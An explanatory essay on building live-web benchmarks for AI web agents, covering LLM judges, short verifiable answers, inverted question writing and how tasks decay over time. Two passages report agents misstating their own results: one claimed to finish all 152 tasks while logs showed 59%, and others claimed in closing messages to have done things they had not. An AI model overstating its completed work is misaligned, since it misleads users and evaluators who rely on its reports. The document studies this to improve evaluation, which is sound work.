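# Designing live-web tasks with stable, easily verified answers

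## Why web tasks are hard to score, and what makes an answer checkable

A web agent is an AI model that searches, reads and operates websites over many steps to carry out a task for someone. Developers compare web agents using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. Many benchmarks use the live web, the public internet as it is at the time of the test, which the tester doesn't control. The tasks are fairly easy to write, but the rules are hard to write even when an ordinary user would think the task perfectly clear.

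### A flight from Seattle to Boston

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give the example web task "book the cheapest available flight from Seattle to Boston on June 3rd". Nobody can write a reference answer for this task in advance. Fares change during the day and seats sell out, so the right answer at noon may be wrong by three o'clock. Two airlines may also charge the same lowest fare, in which case either flight is correct, and a fare may be the cheapest only because it excludes baggage.

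A booking site can also drop the route, redesign its search form, or stop the agent with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next, and the benchmark recorded a failure. Changes in websites or facts that make a task impossible, or its reference answer wrong, are called drift.

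A tester who looks up the fare by hand while the agent works would have to do it again for every agent and every run, and two agents that ran a week apart would still have faced different tasks. Knowing the fare would not always be enough to score the answer, since users differ in what they will accept. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, but they concede that this leaves room for dispute, such as over whether an agent succeeds if it reserves a restaurant table through a different booking service from the one the user requested.

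Tasks like the flight example are common. *WebVoyager* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark on 15 live websites, consists mostly of questions with open-ended answers. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 22.3% of WebVoyager's tasks had answers that its creators expected to hold even in the short term. WebVoyager therefore relied mainly on people, who reviewed each trajectory (the full record of what the agent saw and did during the task) and marked it as a success or a failure.

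### Letting a language model decide

Human graders are slow and expensive, and agents' own reports of success are unreliable. In *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) ran agents on mock websites that log every action. One agent reported finishing all 152 tasks, but according to the log it had finished 59% of them. The usual alternative to human grading is an LLM judge, a language model like those behind ChatGPT that reads the agent's answer or the record of its steps and decides whether the answer is correct. *WebVoyager* used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, to judge each task from the task description, the agent's reply and the last few screenshots. According to Rosset and colleagues, its verdicts on 300 tasks matched those of human graders 85.3% of the time, about as often as the human graders agreed with one another.

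*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower figure from Anupam and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, agrees with people only 68% of the time when it evaluates agents' trajectories. This figure measures agreement about which of two agents did better, rather than whether an agent succeeded. Users submitted their own tasks, two agents attempted each one, and the user voted for the first agent, the second, or a tie. GPT-4o then cast the same three-way vote on 25 of these tasks, a sample small enough to leave the 68% uncertain by some 17 points in either direction. A second judge, o4-mini, reached 58%. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79% when the researchers removed the animated screen recordings and gave it only the written record.

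People did not do well at this either. When fresh volunteers voted on the same 25 tasks, they agreed with one another 57.6% of the time, and their majority vote matched the original user's on 63.2% of the questions. With ties excluded, their agreement with one another rose to 83%. So the 68% reflects differences in taste and in willingness to call a tie at least as much as it reflects errors by the judge. It is weak evidence about how well a model can tell a completed task from a failed one.

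Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, ran six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites and had at least two people label every trajectory. WebVoyager's judging method agreed with the human labels on only 73.9% of trajectories with GPT-4o as the judge, and on 78.7% with o4-mini. The main problem was that agents claimed in their closing messages to have done things they had not done, and the judge accepted those claims. Agreement also fell as trajectories grew longer, because the judge received more screenshots than it could use. Xue and colleagues built a replacement, WebJudge, that ignores the closing message. It lists the task's requirements, rates each screenshot for relevance, discards the low-rated ones, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. Agreement rose to 85.7% with o4-mini.

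A judge can agree with experts at that rate and still make most of its errors in one direction. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 LLM judges with expert labels on 1,302 trajectories and reported each judge's precision, which is the share of the runs it passed that the experts also passed. No judge exceeded 70%, so roughly three in ten of the successes reported by even the best judge were failures. By comparison, two experts who labelled the same trajectories agreed with each other 89.3% of the time.

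Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, retested the older judges in 2026 on two sets of trajectories from a small Microsoft agent. WebVoyager's judge agreed with human labels on 67% of the first set and 48% of the second, while WebJudge agreed on 72% and 64%. Using a newer model as the judge helped less than one might expect. On the first set, it made WebVoyager's judge pass far fewer failed runs but reject 44% of the genuine successes, up from 24%. The team's own verifier writes its list of criteria before it sees the trajectory, then looks for the screenshots relevant to each criterion. It reached 81% and 88% agreement and almost never passed a failed run, though it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. The 88% calls for some caution because the people who labelled that set could see the list of criteria, which may have raised their agreement with the verifier.

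The published score depends heavily on the choice of judge. On WebVoyager's tasks, the benchmark's own judge gave an agent built on GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6%, while the new verifier gave the same trajectories 71.0%. Human labels cannot simply settle the disagreement. When the annotators of the second set saw the verifier's reasoning, they reversed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always because it pointed to a failure they had missed.

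Measurements from the second half of 2026 are mostly higher. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge modeled on WebJudge agreed with people on 129 of 150 cases (86.0%). In *EVIDENT* (2026), three judges matched human labels on 88% to 92% of 126 trajectories, and most disagreements were about the evidence for an answer rather than whether the agent had completed the task. But accuracy was lower in *VeriCUA* (2026), where a plain judge that looked at screenshots was right on 78.4% of phone tasks and 73.4% of desktop tasks.

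Narrower questions seem to help most. The judge in *PersonaTrail* (2026) assessed one tightly worded criterion at a time and agreed with people on 88% to 97% of cases. The judge in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) had the reference answers and agreed with people on 48 of 50 cases (96%). That figure somewhat overstates the judge's skill, because people had marked 43 of the 50 answers wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 86%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.83. Rosset and colleagues' verifier reached 0.64 and 0.58 without reference answers.

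*Mind2Web 2* (2025) takes the narrowing furthest. It breaks each task into a tree of small yes-or-no checks, such as whether a cited page shows the stated price, and uses a separate judging program for each task. In a sample of 720 checks, the judge made seven errors, so 99% of the checks were correct. But a task has 34 checks on average, and if errors were independent, only about 72% of tasks that size would have every check right, although many single errors would not change the overall verdict. The 130 tasks and their judging programs also took at least 1,000 hours of human work.

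### Four properties of a checkable answer

If judges do best when little remains to judge, a benchmark designer can choose questions whose answers need hardly any judgement. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about Korea, requires its question writers to use answers that are short, unique, stable, hard to find by direct search and easy to verify once found. One question starts from item 29 in the Korean-language section of a June 2018 mock university entrance exam. The item discusses a poet's work, and the question asks for the title of the thirteenth poem in the tenth collection that this poet published while alive. The answer is "Flowers Rising Upward".

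A short answer can be compared directly with the reference answer. Lee and colleagues still use a language model for this, but only to extract the final answer from the agent's reply and match it to the reference, which is a far smaller job than reading a trajectory. The flight task can't be scored this way because it ends in a booking, not a text answer.

An answer is unique if every other answer is wrong. If two airlines offer the same fare but the answer key lists only one, an agent that names the other would be marked wrong even though its answer is just as good.

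A stable answer rests on a time-invariant fact, one that will not change after someone writes the question, such as the order of poems in a printed book rather than a fare. But the pages that report a stable fact may not last. If every site that lists the book's contents disappears, the reference answer remains correct but the question becomes impossible to answer from the web.

A question about the capital of France could have all three of these properties, yet it tests nothing about browsing. The fourth property is therefore that the answer must be easier to check than to find. In this example, the agent must identify the exam item, the work and the poet, put the collections in order and then find a table of contents. Someone who already knows the path only has to open the right pages. The question writer does this once, and each test afterwards only requires comparing two titles. *Mind2Web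 2* also relies on answers being easier to check than to find, but it lacks the other three properties, which is why it needs such an elaborate judge.

*Mind2Web 2* criticizes short-answer benchmarks for "systematically deviating from the true user query distribution." Few people, for example, want to know the title of the thirteenth poem in a poet's tenth book. Xue and colleagues call the restriction to time-invariant answers a reasonable compromise, but point out that it rules out tasks that depend on current information and procedural tasks that end in no answer, and the flight booking is both.

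### Reproducibility, realism and three designs

A score is reproducible if another tester would get the same score by running the same agent on the same tasks later, apart from the agent's own random variation. This requires that the agent meet the same conditions each time and that the scorer give the same verdict on the same behaviour. A test is realistic if it resembles actual use, both in its requests, which should be ones that people would make, and in its surroundings, since real websites have pop-ups, cookie notices and slow pages. A benchmark can be realistic in one of these respects and artificial in the other. Yuan and colleagues regard the conflict between realism and reproducibility as basic to the field, and add the cost of writing tasks by hand as a third constraint.

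Designers have dealt with the conflict in three main ways. One is to ask short-answer questions on the live web, as in OpenAI's BrowseComp. The websites are real and the scoring is simple, but the requests are artificial and the tester can't control the pages. For example, the answer to another question from Lee and colleagues is a song that is the fourth track on a 2025 album, has a title of five Korean characters, and contains the word for "it's okay" seven times.

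The second design is the replica, a website that copies or resembles a real one but that the tester hosts and can reset. WebArena is the best-known early example. Because the tester controls the site's data, the task can be an everyday request. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) includes a flight-search site modeled on Google Flights, where the agent must find the fastest one-way economy flight from New York to Los Angeles on a given date. The flight data are the same in every run, and if several flights tie, the agent must take the first one listed after sorting by speed, so the task has exactly one right result.

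A fixed corpus, the third design, is a frozen collection of documents that the agent searches instead of the live web. BrowseComp-Plus pairs BrowseComp's questions with a fairly small corpus. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) introduces a larger variant, BrowseComp-Wikipedia, in which the agent must find the page that holds the answer among tens of millions of Wikipedia documents. With a fixed corpus, every agent searches the same documents no matter when it is tested, but it can't be tested on interactive tasks such as filling in forms or booking flights.

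## How question writers make answers hard to find, unique and lasting

Live-web tests need questions whose answers are hard to find, unique and lasting. Several teams have published the instructions they gave their question writers, and a few have also published how many drafts failed each check. These counts are better evidence than the instructions because they show how often writers broke rules they knew, while the instructions show only what a team intended.

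### Rules from 2023 and 2024

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) set out early rules for its collection of 466 questions for AI assistants. Each question must have one correct answer, consisting of a number, a few words or a short list, so that a simple program can compare it with the reference answer without a language model. One question asks how many people enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health, and the answer is 90. Because the question names the website, it still has one correct answer if another page gives a different number. If the page might change, the writer could also name a version, as in a question about the butterfat in a pint of ice cream that relies on the federal standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020.

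Two more people then answered each question independently, and the team accepted the question if all three answers matched. Only 68% of the questions passed as first written, and the team corrected or dropped the rest. It estimates that each question took about two hours of work in total. Mialon and colleagues concede that some questions sound unnatural because of the details added to rule out a second answer. A real user would ask something vaguer and accept an answer that cites a trustworthy source, but such answers are hard to score.

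*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach to time, sorting the 600 questions in its benchmark, FreshQA, by how fast their answers change. Some answers almost never change, such as the breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping. Others change over several years (how many models Tesla sells) or within a year (Brad Pitt's most recent film). A fourth group contains questions with false premises, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he did not play.

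The team promised to update the changing answers regularly rather than freeze them. They gave each question a date for its next review and left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. This lets the questions stay natural, but because the answer key changes, scores are strictly comparable only between models tested around the same time, such as in the same week.

Even the sorting can go out of date. One of the "never-changing" questions is whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. The correct answer was no in 2022 and became yes in 2023, so a "never-changing" answer may be one that changed in the past but won't change again.

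For *AssistantBench*, Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) wanted requests that people really make, so they asked participants for time-consuming web tasks they had recently carried out. They had other people write variations and kept 214 tasks whose answers seemed unlikely to change soon, adding a date where necessary. They had to leave out, for example, one participant's question about whether any Billy Joel tickets under $100 were still available that year. By their own classification, 43.5% of the tasks have a date that fixes the answer permanently, as when the task is to find which Vanguard fund rose most between 2013 and 2023. The answers to another 15.4% should stay the same for a few years. The answers to the remaining 41.1%, which include details such as gym class times, seemed likely to stay the same for only about a year.

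AssistantBench's scoring also allows for small changes in numerical answers over time. The score is 1 − log₁₀(larger ÷ smaller), where the two numbers are the agent's answer and the reference answer, with a minimum of zero. If a fee has risen from $100 to $110 since someone wrote the task, an agent that reports the new fee still gets 0.96. But an agent that reports double the right fee gets 0.70, so plain mistakes also get a lot of credit.

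OpenAI's SimpleQA has the strictest rule about time. Its 4,326 short questions test what models know rather than how they browse, but its rules suit web questions equally well. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) required answers that would not change and that nobody could dispute. A writer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct. The writer had to ask which city or which company. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer and judged whether the answer would stay the same over time.

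Some faulty questions still got through. One was about the year in which an exhibition in Canada displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but this happened in both 2014 and 2015. Two people had agreed on an answer, with sources from at least two different websites, but two people can find the same correct answer and both miss the other. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting AI models for national use, tests its models on a cleaned version called SimpleQA Verified, whose makers addressed wrong labels, repeated questions and an uneven choice of topics.

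For a web agent, though, most of these questions are too easy. One is about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and anyone with a search engine can find a list of winners. Writers also needed a way to make clear, lasting answers hard to find.

### Writing a question backwards

Question writers usually create an inverted question, starting with a known answer and choosing a set of clues that only this answer satisfies. OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in April 2025, made the method popular. It has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how BrowseComp's writers worked. Two later benchmarks, one Chinese and one Korean, used similar steps and published more of the details.

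The writer starts by choosing a fact. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese benchmark, recruited ten writers with master's degrees or doctorates and asked them for facts that were not common knowledge but that a reader could confirm without interpretation. For the Korean benchmark, Lee and colleagues also told writers to avoid answers that have their own web page if that page would give the answer away, since a solver could then find it without following any of the clues.

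Next the writer adds clues. One BrowseComp question is about a short-lived television series from the 1990s. One of its actors was born in Tennessee, another was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who worked in law enforcement for more than thirty years. Many series match any one of these clues, but the writer expects only one to match them all. Lee and colleagues require at least four such clues, or a chain of at least four steps in which each answer leads to the next.

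*LakeQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a writer builds a long chain. Its agents search a fixed corpus of about 40 million files, but the same writing method applies. One writer started from Clinton Hill, a neighborhood in Brooklyn, and listed the neighborhoods next to it. The writer then found the elementary schools there, kept those with small classes between 2008 and 2011, and picked the one with the fewest violent incidents. The writer also had to disguise the sources. The incident records are in a file with "vadir" in its name, and a question containing that word would lead straight to it, so the team's guidelines call for a plain description instead.

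The third step is to try simple searches. Zhou and colleagues had their writers try three keyword combinations on each of three search engines, Baidu, Bing and Google. If the answer appeared on the first page of results from any engine, the writer revised the question. Many drafts fail tests like this. Lee and colleagues had an AI agent write Korean questions by working backwards from web pages, and they discarded 168 of its 268 candidates. For most of those discarded, the answer came up directly in the search results.

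Fourth, the team tests the question on current models. BrowseComp's writers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve their questions. For BrowseComp-ZH, writers revised a question if both GPT-4o and DeepSeek reliably found the answer online with little effort. This step makes early scores harder to interpret, because a model's low score is weak evidence about its ability if the team removed every question it could answer.

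It is less clear whether questions chosen this way are hard in general or only for the models used to filter them. SimpleQA's writers filtered against OpenAI's models, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a rival company, answered only 28.9% correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, which suggests the questions are hard in general. But the machine-written Korean questions, which Lee and colleagues kept only if two small models failed them, were easier for people than the handwritten ones. Native speakers with 30 minutes per question solved 8 of 30 machine-written questions and 1 of 30 handwritten ones. GPT-5.5 did better on the handwritten questions, solving 15 of them and 11 of the machine-written ones. The samples are small, but filtering against models seems to select for weaknesses that people may not share.

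The last step is to time a human solver. BrowseComp's writers checked that another person could not answer the question within ten minutes, and Zhou and colleagues used the same limit, allowing search engines but no language models. Like the tests with searches and models, this test can show that a question is not easy, but not that it has an answer. If a question contains a false clue, or if its evidence has disappeared, nobody will solve it in ten minutes, and it will pass as a hard question.

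### How many drafts had a second answer

BrowseComp-ZH is the best source on how often writers miss a rival answer, because Zhou and colleagues counted the questions they rejected. The writers produced 480 drafts that had passed the searches and the model tests. Other writers on the team then tried to solve them, and the team dropped the 76 they solved within ten minutes, which left 404. To look for second answers, the team gave these questions to several of the strongest AI systems of the time, including OpenAI's Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whenever a system's answer differed from the reference answer, a person checked whether it also satisfied every clue. The team dropped the 115 questions that turned out to have a second valid answer and published the remaining 289.

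So 28% of the questions that had passed every test of difficulty had at least two correct answers, even though their writers had chosen the clues to allow only one. The real share was probably higher, because this check finds another correct answer only if an AI system proposes it. The best system later answered just 42.9% of the published questions correctly, so the systems presumably missed many of the other correct answers too.

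Lee and colleagues used a similar check a year later with stronger models. When a model gave a concrete answer that differed from the reference answer, they considered whether it was a plausible alternative and, if so, revised or removed the question. The method improves as models do, so a team could now run 2026 models on a 2025 benchmark and probably find plausible alternatives that nobody saw at the time.

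### The arithmetic of clues

A made-up example shows why a few ordinary clues can single out one answer, and why writers so often misjudge them. Suppose there are 200,000 films, and a writer picks one and describes it with four clues. It dates from the 1950s (true of 5% of films), its director used to be a cameraman (2%), it takes place mostly on a ship (1%), and its hero is a naval officer (1%). If the clues are independent, meaning that one being true makes the others neither more nor less likely, the number of other films that match all four by chance should be about

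200,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02.

About one in fifty questions written to this pattern would then have more than one valid answer, or about 25 questions in a benchmark the size of BrowseComp.

A solver who has only the clues needs about 500 times as many lookups as a checker who already has the title. Even the narrowest single clue leaves the solver with 2,000 films. Testing the other 1% clue on each of them takes 2,000 lookups and leaves about 20 films, and testing the 2% clue on those takes 20 more. The checker needs four lookups, one for each clue.

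That ratio depends on the clues being hard to search for. If a film database let users filter by decade, setting, hero and the director's earlier career at once, a single query would return the answer. A clue about the actor's father working in law enforcement is useful to a writer because the information is on the web, but hardly anyone has put it in a searchable table.

The Korean benchmark allows a rough comparison between the time needed to write a question and the time needed to solve it. Lee and colleagues paid writers for batches of 10 to 15 questions and estimated that each batch took about four hours, or 16 to 24 minutes a question. Native speakers who had 30 minutes, longer than the estimated writing time, failed on 29 of the 30 handwritten questions in the sample.

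Checking an answer can take longer than the film example suggests. OpenAI published BrowseComp's questions and answers without the pages that support them. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI model to suggest supporting pages and had students confirm that the pages supported every clue. The students spent more than 400 hours on 1,005 questions, or about 24 minutes per question, even though they already had the answers and lists of likely pages. Anyone who wants to know whether a reference answer is right has to do this work, though scoring an agent doesn't require it.

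The estimate of 0.02 also assumes independence, and the film clues are clearly not independent. Films set on ships are often about the navy. Suppose that 40% of them have a naval officer as the hero, instead of the 1% that holds for films in general. The expected number of chance matches is then

200,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.8.

That is forty times the first estimate, and it gives the question a better than even chance of having a rival answer. Each of the four clues is as rare as before, but the fourth adds very little once the solver knows the third. A sequel would be an even bigger problem, because it may share the director, the ship, the hero and the decade. Writers tend to choose clues by reading about a single subject, and such facts are often correlated. This may help to explain why the rate of rivals in BrowseComp-ZH was so far above one in fifty.

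A writer can't be certain that only one film fits the clues. That would require showing that each of the other 199,999 films fails at least one clue, but no complete list of films exists, and for many obscure ones nobody has recorded what the director did before. Finding a second film that fits shows that the question is faulty, but a long search that finds none only makes it less likely that one exists.

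A question with several steps can be easier to make unique if its last step allows only one answer. A printed book of poems has only one thirteenth poem, so the writer of the Korean question about "Flowers Rising Upward" did not need to rule out thousands of other poems. The writer did have to make sure that the earlier steps led to only one exam item, one poet and one tenth collection. A later edition with the poems in a different order could still give the question a second answer.

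### Making a changing answer stand still

Writers usually rewrite a question whose answer changes over time by fixing the date, the edition or the source, so that the answer stays the same. In the table of examples, the first rewrite is from Wei and colleagues and the third is from Mialon and colleagues. The second applies the method to a question from Vu and colleagues, and the last to the flight from Seattle to Boston.

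| Changing question | Time-invariant version | What the writer fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*? | Who is Meredith's partner in Season 13? | The edition |
| Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently? | Which game won the award in 2023? | The date |
| How does this ice cream compare with the federal butterfat standard? | How does it compare with the standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020? | The source and its date |
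| What is the cheapest flight from Seattle to Boston on June 3rd? | What is the lowest fare on this saved page of search results? | The source |

Teams disagree about whether a writer may add a date to a question. Wei and colleagues banned the phrase "as of 2023" because it would make the questions seem contrived. Lee and colleagues require a reference date whenever a fact is sensitive to time, and one of GAIA's sample questions contains the words "As of August 2023". The ban also has a practical justification. Season 13 of a television series is finished, and pages about it will go on describing it, but a question about how things stood in August 2023 may force the solver to work out what a page contained then, and many websites keep no old versions.

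Clues, like answers, must stay true over time. One BrowseComp-ZH question asks for a television drama whose leading actress has a current husband from Huzhou, a city in eastern China. The answer, *Love of Parents*, won't change, but if the actress divorced and married someone from elsewhere, the clue would become false and a careful agent could reject the right answer. Reviewers of the Korean questions looked for such unstable clues.

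Rewriting a question can narrow what it tests. The answer to the flight question is now a number on a saved page, so the question no longer tests whether the agent can book anything or tell a current fare from an old one.

Fixed answers are also easier to memorize. A model may have read about the 2023 award winner during training and can then answer without opening a page, but it can't have read about a winner announced after its training ended. In tests by Vu and colleagues in April 2023, GPT-4 without web access never got more than 15% of the fast-changing questions right. Questions whose answers change make the agent look things up, and writers lose that benefit when they fix the answer.

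The need for lasting answers may also skew the choice of subjects toward entertainment. Entertainment and media account for 36% of the handwritten Korean questions. In BrowseComp-ZH, film and television is the largest group, at 15.6%, while policy and law make up 3.5%. The writers' own interests explain some of this, but films and albums are also convenient subjects because their casts and track lists don't change after release, whereas laws and public policies do.

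### BrowseComp scores from 2025 to 2026

A question can become easier even if its answer stays the same. Allabadi and colleagues report that when BrowseComp launched, most of the systems OpenAI tested scored below 10%, and the best reached about 50% with specialized methods and a lot of computing. They then tried 60 of the questions on an open-source agent and on commercial systems from Anthropic and Google. None of the three answered any correctly, but an improved version of the open-source agent answered six correctly.

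Steel.dev's public leaderboard of agent scores lists 77.9% for GPT-5.2 Pro by December 2025. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports 91.5%.

| Date of report | System | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Most systems at launch | Under 10% |
| April 2025 | Best system at launch | About 50% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 89.3% |
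| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents in parallel | 92.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

Small models have improved as well. In September 2026 AREX-2, an open model with only 27 billion parameters, reached 84.0%.

The differences among the top scores mean very little. With 1,266 questions, chance alone could move a score of 91% by about 1.6 points in either direction, which covers the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The scores also depend on how each company ran its agent. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents. Steel.dev gives two scores for Qwen3.5, 69.0% and 78.6%, from runs that handled older material differently as the agent's record of the task grew. GPT-6 Astra missed only about 108 questions, and some of those may have wrong reference answers.

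BrowseComp's questions were selected because the models of early 2025 failed them, so part of the rise in scores is real progress in searching. Part of it may also come from leaked answers. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* points out that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose the questions and their answers.

New questions written by the same method can still be hard. GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on BrowseComp but 45.67% on the handwritten Korean questions, which Lee and colleagues published in 2026. The language and newness of the questions may both have contributed to the gap. The limit of ten searches per question may have contributed too, since GPT-5.5 used 9.2 on average when it got the answer wrong. When Lee and colleagues raised the limit to twenty for two weaker models on 100 questions, one gained four points and the other lost one, but this doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would have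 done with more searches.

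## Repeated checks of live-web tasks: how fast they go out of date

Task writers can keep a reference answer true by fixing a date or an edition, but they can't control the website the agent must use. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) say in *Fara-1.5* that time-sensitive tasks on live websites quickly become invalid, which is one reason they also train their agents on artificial sites. A few teams have rechecked old tasks and counted how many still work, which gives a rough idea of how quickly tasks become invalid.

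### Mind2Web after one year and after two

Two of the counts start from tasks in Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of everyday web tasks written by crowdworkers, each with a recording of the steps that complete it. About a year after the dataset's release, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, tried 780 of the tasks on the live websites. They had already left out tasks that mentioned particular dates or times, but 96 (12%) still no longer worked because a site had changed its content or the way it operated. They also dropped 142 tasks that were ambiguous or hard to score, faults unrelated to the tasks' age.

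The remaining 542 tasks became a benchmark called Mind2Web-Live, which Pan and colleagues tracked for three months. Seven tasks expired in that time. For another 11, the recorded steps no longer matched the site, and the team recorded them again.

Xue and colleagues made the later count in 2025, about two years after Mind2Web's release, while building their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. Of 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks, they found that 47% were either invalid or had outdated recordings. They called a task invalid if it could no longer produce a valid result because the site's structure had changed, the site had lost a feature, or the task itself was out of date. Of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, only 167 came straight from Mind2Web. Another 24 were rewritten Mind2Web tasks, 34 came from Mind2Web-Live, and 75 were new.

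### The arithmetic of decay

Suppose that tasks break at a constant rate, so that the same share of the surviving tasks breaks every year. If a share p has broken after T years, the half-life, which is the time until half the tasks are broken, is

T × ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − p).

For the two Mind2Web counts this gives

12% after one year: 1 × 0.693 ÷ 0.128 = 5.4 years

47% after two years: 2 × 0.693 ÷ 0.635 = 2.2 years.

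A benchmark of 300 tasks would lose about 19 in six months at the slower rate and about 44 at the faster one. At the faster rate, an unchanged agent's score would fall from 60% to about 51% over those six months.

The two half-lives can't both be right for the same dataset. At the slower rate, two years would have broken 23% of the tasks, not 47%. It is more likely that the teams counted different things than that decay sped up in the second year, though it may have. Pan and colleagues' 12% covers only tasks that no longer worked. Xue and colleagues also counted tasks whose recorded steps were out of date, and many of these may still have been possible by another route. An outdated recording makes a benchmark unreliable if it compares the agent's steps with the recorded ones, but matters little if a judge looks only at the outcome.

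The three-month follow-up gives a way to adjust for this. In that period, 7 tasks expired but 18 needed some kind of repair, about 2.6 times as many. If the same ratio held earlier, counting outdated recordings too raises the yearly rate from 0.128 in the first calculation to about 0.33. At that rate, 48% of the tasks would break within two years, almost exactly the share that Xue and colleagues found. The close match is partly luck, since the ratio is based on only 18 repaired tasks, and Xue and colleagues drew their sample from the whole dataset, presumably including tasks with dates. Still, the two teams may well have seen similar rates of decay.

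The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Seven expired tasks out of 542 in three months comes to about 5% a year, less than half the rate of the first year. Seven is a small sample, but the yearly rate is probably between 2% and 10%. The rate may have fallen because fragile tasks tend to break first, and these 542 had already survived a year. If so, a benchmark loses tasks fastest when it is new, and a half-life calculated from its first year is too short for the tasks that remain.

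### Wrong answers and blocked sites

Most Mind2Web tasks require the agent to do something on a site. In WebRetriever, a 2026 benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites, each task has a single answer that the tester can check exactly. For one task, the agent must find Bolivia's 2024 "group grievance" score on the Fragile States Index, which appears only when the agent hovers over a chart. In *WebFovea*, Han (2026) used 100 of the public tasks to develop an agent and sorted the failures by cause. In 13 tasks the reference answer no longer matched the website, and in 16 the site would not open from Han's network.

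WebRetriever's paper appeared in July 2026, and Han's official test runs took place around the start of September. If all 13 mismatches had arisen in those two months, the half-life would be about ten months. That is almost certainly too short, because the tasks must be older than the paper and some of the mismatches were not caused by the passage of time. In one case, the reference answer and the site used different definitions of global warming potential, one over 100 years and the other over 20, so the reference answer may have been wrong when it was written.

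The 16 unreachable sites are a different kind of failure, because they may open normally for a tester in another country. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Back to Basics*, where they cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536. They dropped 48 tasks that earlier teams had listed as impossible, 16 whose wording was out of date, and all 43 tasks on the Cambridge Dictionary site, where 93% of attempts ended with the agent reporting a check for automated visitors. Dictionary entries hardly change from year to year, so the dictionary tasks may have been some of the most stable in the benchmark, but the team couldn't test them.

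They also cut Online-Mind2Web from 300 tasks to 280, this time only because nine sites had blocked the agent in at least half of its attempts. Bot checks became more frequent as requests from one address increased, so heavy testing can make a site harder to test on. The team waited two minutes between attempts on the same site to reduce these checks.

| Tasks rechecked | Time since release | What counted as broken | Share |
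|---|---|---|---|
| 780 from Mind2Web, none with dates | About 1 year | Task no longer works | 12% |
| 650 from Mind2Web | About 2 years | Task invalid or recording outdated | 47% |
| 100 from WebRetriever | About 2 months | Answer outdated or defined differently | 13% |
| The same 100 | About 2 months | Site unreachable from one network | 16% |
| 643 from WebVoyager | Over 2 years | Task impossible, blocked or outdated in wording | 17% |

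The shares in the last column don't all measure the same thing, so they can't be ranked directly. WebVoyager looks more durable than Mind2Web partly because Pham-Dinh and colleagues updated the dates in tasks that would otherwise have expired. The shares also depend on judgements about which tasks are impossible. The list Pham-Dinh and colleagues used has 48 impossible tasks, but the makers of an agent called Browser Use had earlier counted 55. Websites rarely bring back a feature they have removed, so the drop probably reflects stricter standards for calling a task impossible.

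### What each repair costs

The simplest way to repair an outdated task is to move its date forward. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 75 WebVoyager tasks have fixed dates. One asks for a hotel in Bali from January 1 to 4, 2024, but a booking site won't sell a room for a past night. The developers of the agent Agent-E added eight months to such dates. Pham-Dinh and colleagues added three years to the dates in 64 tasks. Akkil and colleagues replaced the dates with a formula, so that the stay in Bali always runs from 20 to 24 days after the test.

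All of this takes little work, but it changes the task. On many booking sites the agent must click through a calendar month by month, so a date ten months away takes more steps than one next month. The formula keeps this distance constant, which the other two methods don't. None of the three keeps the prices or the free rooms the same, so the task still has no lasting reference answer. Moving a date can also spoil the wording. One WebVoyager task asks for a hotel in Paris for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024". Three years later, those dates run from a Wednesday to a Friday. (In 2024 they ran from a Sunday to a Tuesday, so the task was odd to begin with.)

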